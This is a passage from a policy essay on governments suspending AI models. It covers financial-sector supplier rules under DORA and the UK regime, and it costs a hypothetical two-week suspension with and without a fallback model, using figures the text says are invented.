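Financial regulators have required some of this preparation for years, because a bank must keep processing payments even if it loses a supplier. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test the plan. Suppliers caused a third of the technology failures in the first annual DORA report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

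DORA also lets European regulators designate a supplier as critical, then inspect it and make recommendations. They designated 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. On December 2, 2026, officials said specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

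Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties" in finance. The Treasury designated four cloud providers in July 2026 and five more firms, including Bloomberg and BlackRock, in November (Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is a specialist AI developer. Regulators oversee only particular services from each firm, so the designation of Google's cloud business does not necessarily cover its AI models. Yet a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found outside AI in 53% of the systems that matter most to British financial firms (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

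In both regimes, banks remain responsible for their own backup plans, whether or not regulators have designated the supplier. Of the regimes' rules, this is the one governments could most usefully extend to hospitals. But banks that are required to test their exit plans may not do it properly, and it is unclear how many have practised losing an AI model. Many exit plans also assume that the old supplier will keep working during a transition of several months, so a bank with such a plan could be unprepared for an order that takes effect the same day.

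### Two weeks without Alder

Suppose the government suspends Alder 2 for two weeks. The table shows how much four users would lose if they had no fallback, and how much they would lose if Alder 1 stayed on and they had already tested it. All the figures are invented.

| User | What stops | Loss with no fallback | Loss with Alder 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with 100 doctors | Dictated notes and the sorting of urgent scans | $83,000 | $20,500 |
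| Bank | The sorting of fraud alerts | $160,000 | $16,000 |
| Software firm with 50 programmers | Help with writing code | $64,000 | $6,400 |
| Lonely person | A conversation every evening | 14 conversations | Perhaps nearly as much |

Without dictation, each doctor spends an extra half hour a day typing. At $150 an hour, this costs $75,000 for all the doctors over ten working days. With Alder 1, each doctor spends five minutes a day correcting its mistakes, which costs $12,500 in total. Radiologists sort the scans by hand in both cases, at a cost of $8,000, because regulators have not cleared the scan tool to run on Alder 1. The bank needs 40 people to check alerts by hand, or four with Alder 1. The programmers lose 20% of their output without AI and 2% with Alder 1.

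The fallback cuts the three organisations' total loss by 86%, from $307,000 to $42,900. It does much less for the lonely person, who may find that Alder 1 has a different manner and no memory of them. A $10 refund for half a month's subscription would hardly help. Advance notice might, especially if it included a helpline number or gave the person time to save old conversations.

Organisations may not keep a backup even when it is in the public interest. If keeping Alder 1 ready costs each of the three organisations $50,000 a year, together they spend $150,000 a year to save $264,100 per suspension. That pays off only if they expect a two-week suspension at least once every 21 months, approximately. Ordinary outages make a backup more valuable, but a hospital would still ignore one of its main benefits, that officials could act sooner against a danger to everyone. This is a good reason for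 governments to require backups in essential services or help pay for them.

### Whether officials would suspend too often

If suspending a model became easy, officials might do it on weak evidence, or to punish a company they disliked. O'Brien and colleagues have a similar worry that if a company sets automatic triggers too low, it will withdraw models unnecessarily and staff will learn to ignore the alarms.

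Some increase in suspensions would be reasonable, though. Gruetzemacher suggests that the harm needed to justify a shutdown should be roughly proportional to the harm the shutdown would do, so a less harmful shutdown needs less justification. On the table's figures, seven suspensions with a fallback would cost the three organisations about as much as one without. The minister who acts at a 10% chance of disaster would also still be waiting too long, because in the earlier example the public interest favoured suspending at about 1.3%.

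The objection is stronger when applied to how long a suspension lasts. Fallbacks and exemptions protect large organisations, the users best able to hire lawyers and lobby for the service to return. Once those organisations are protected, the people still without the service are mostly individuals like the lonely person, and officials could ignore them for months.
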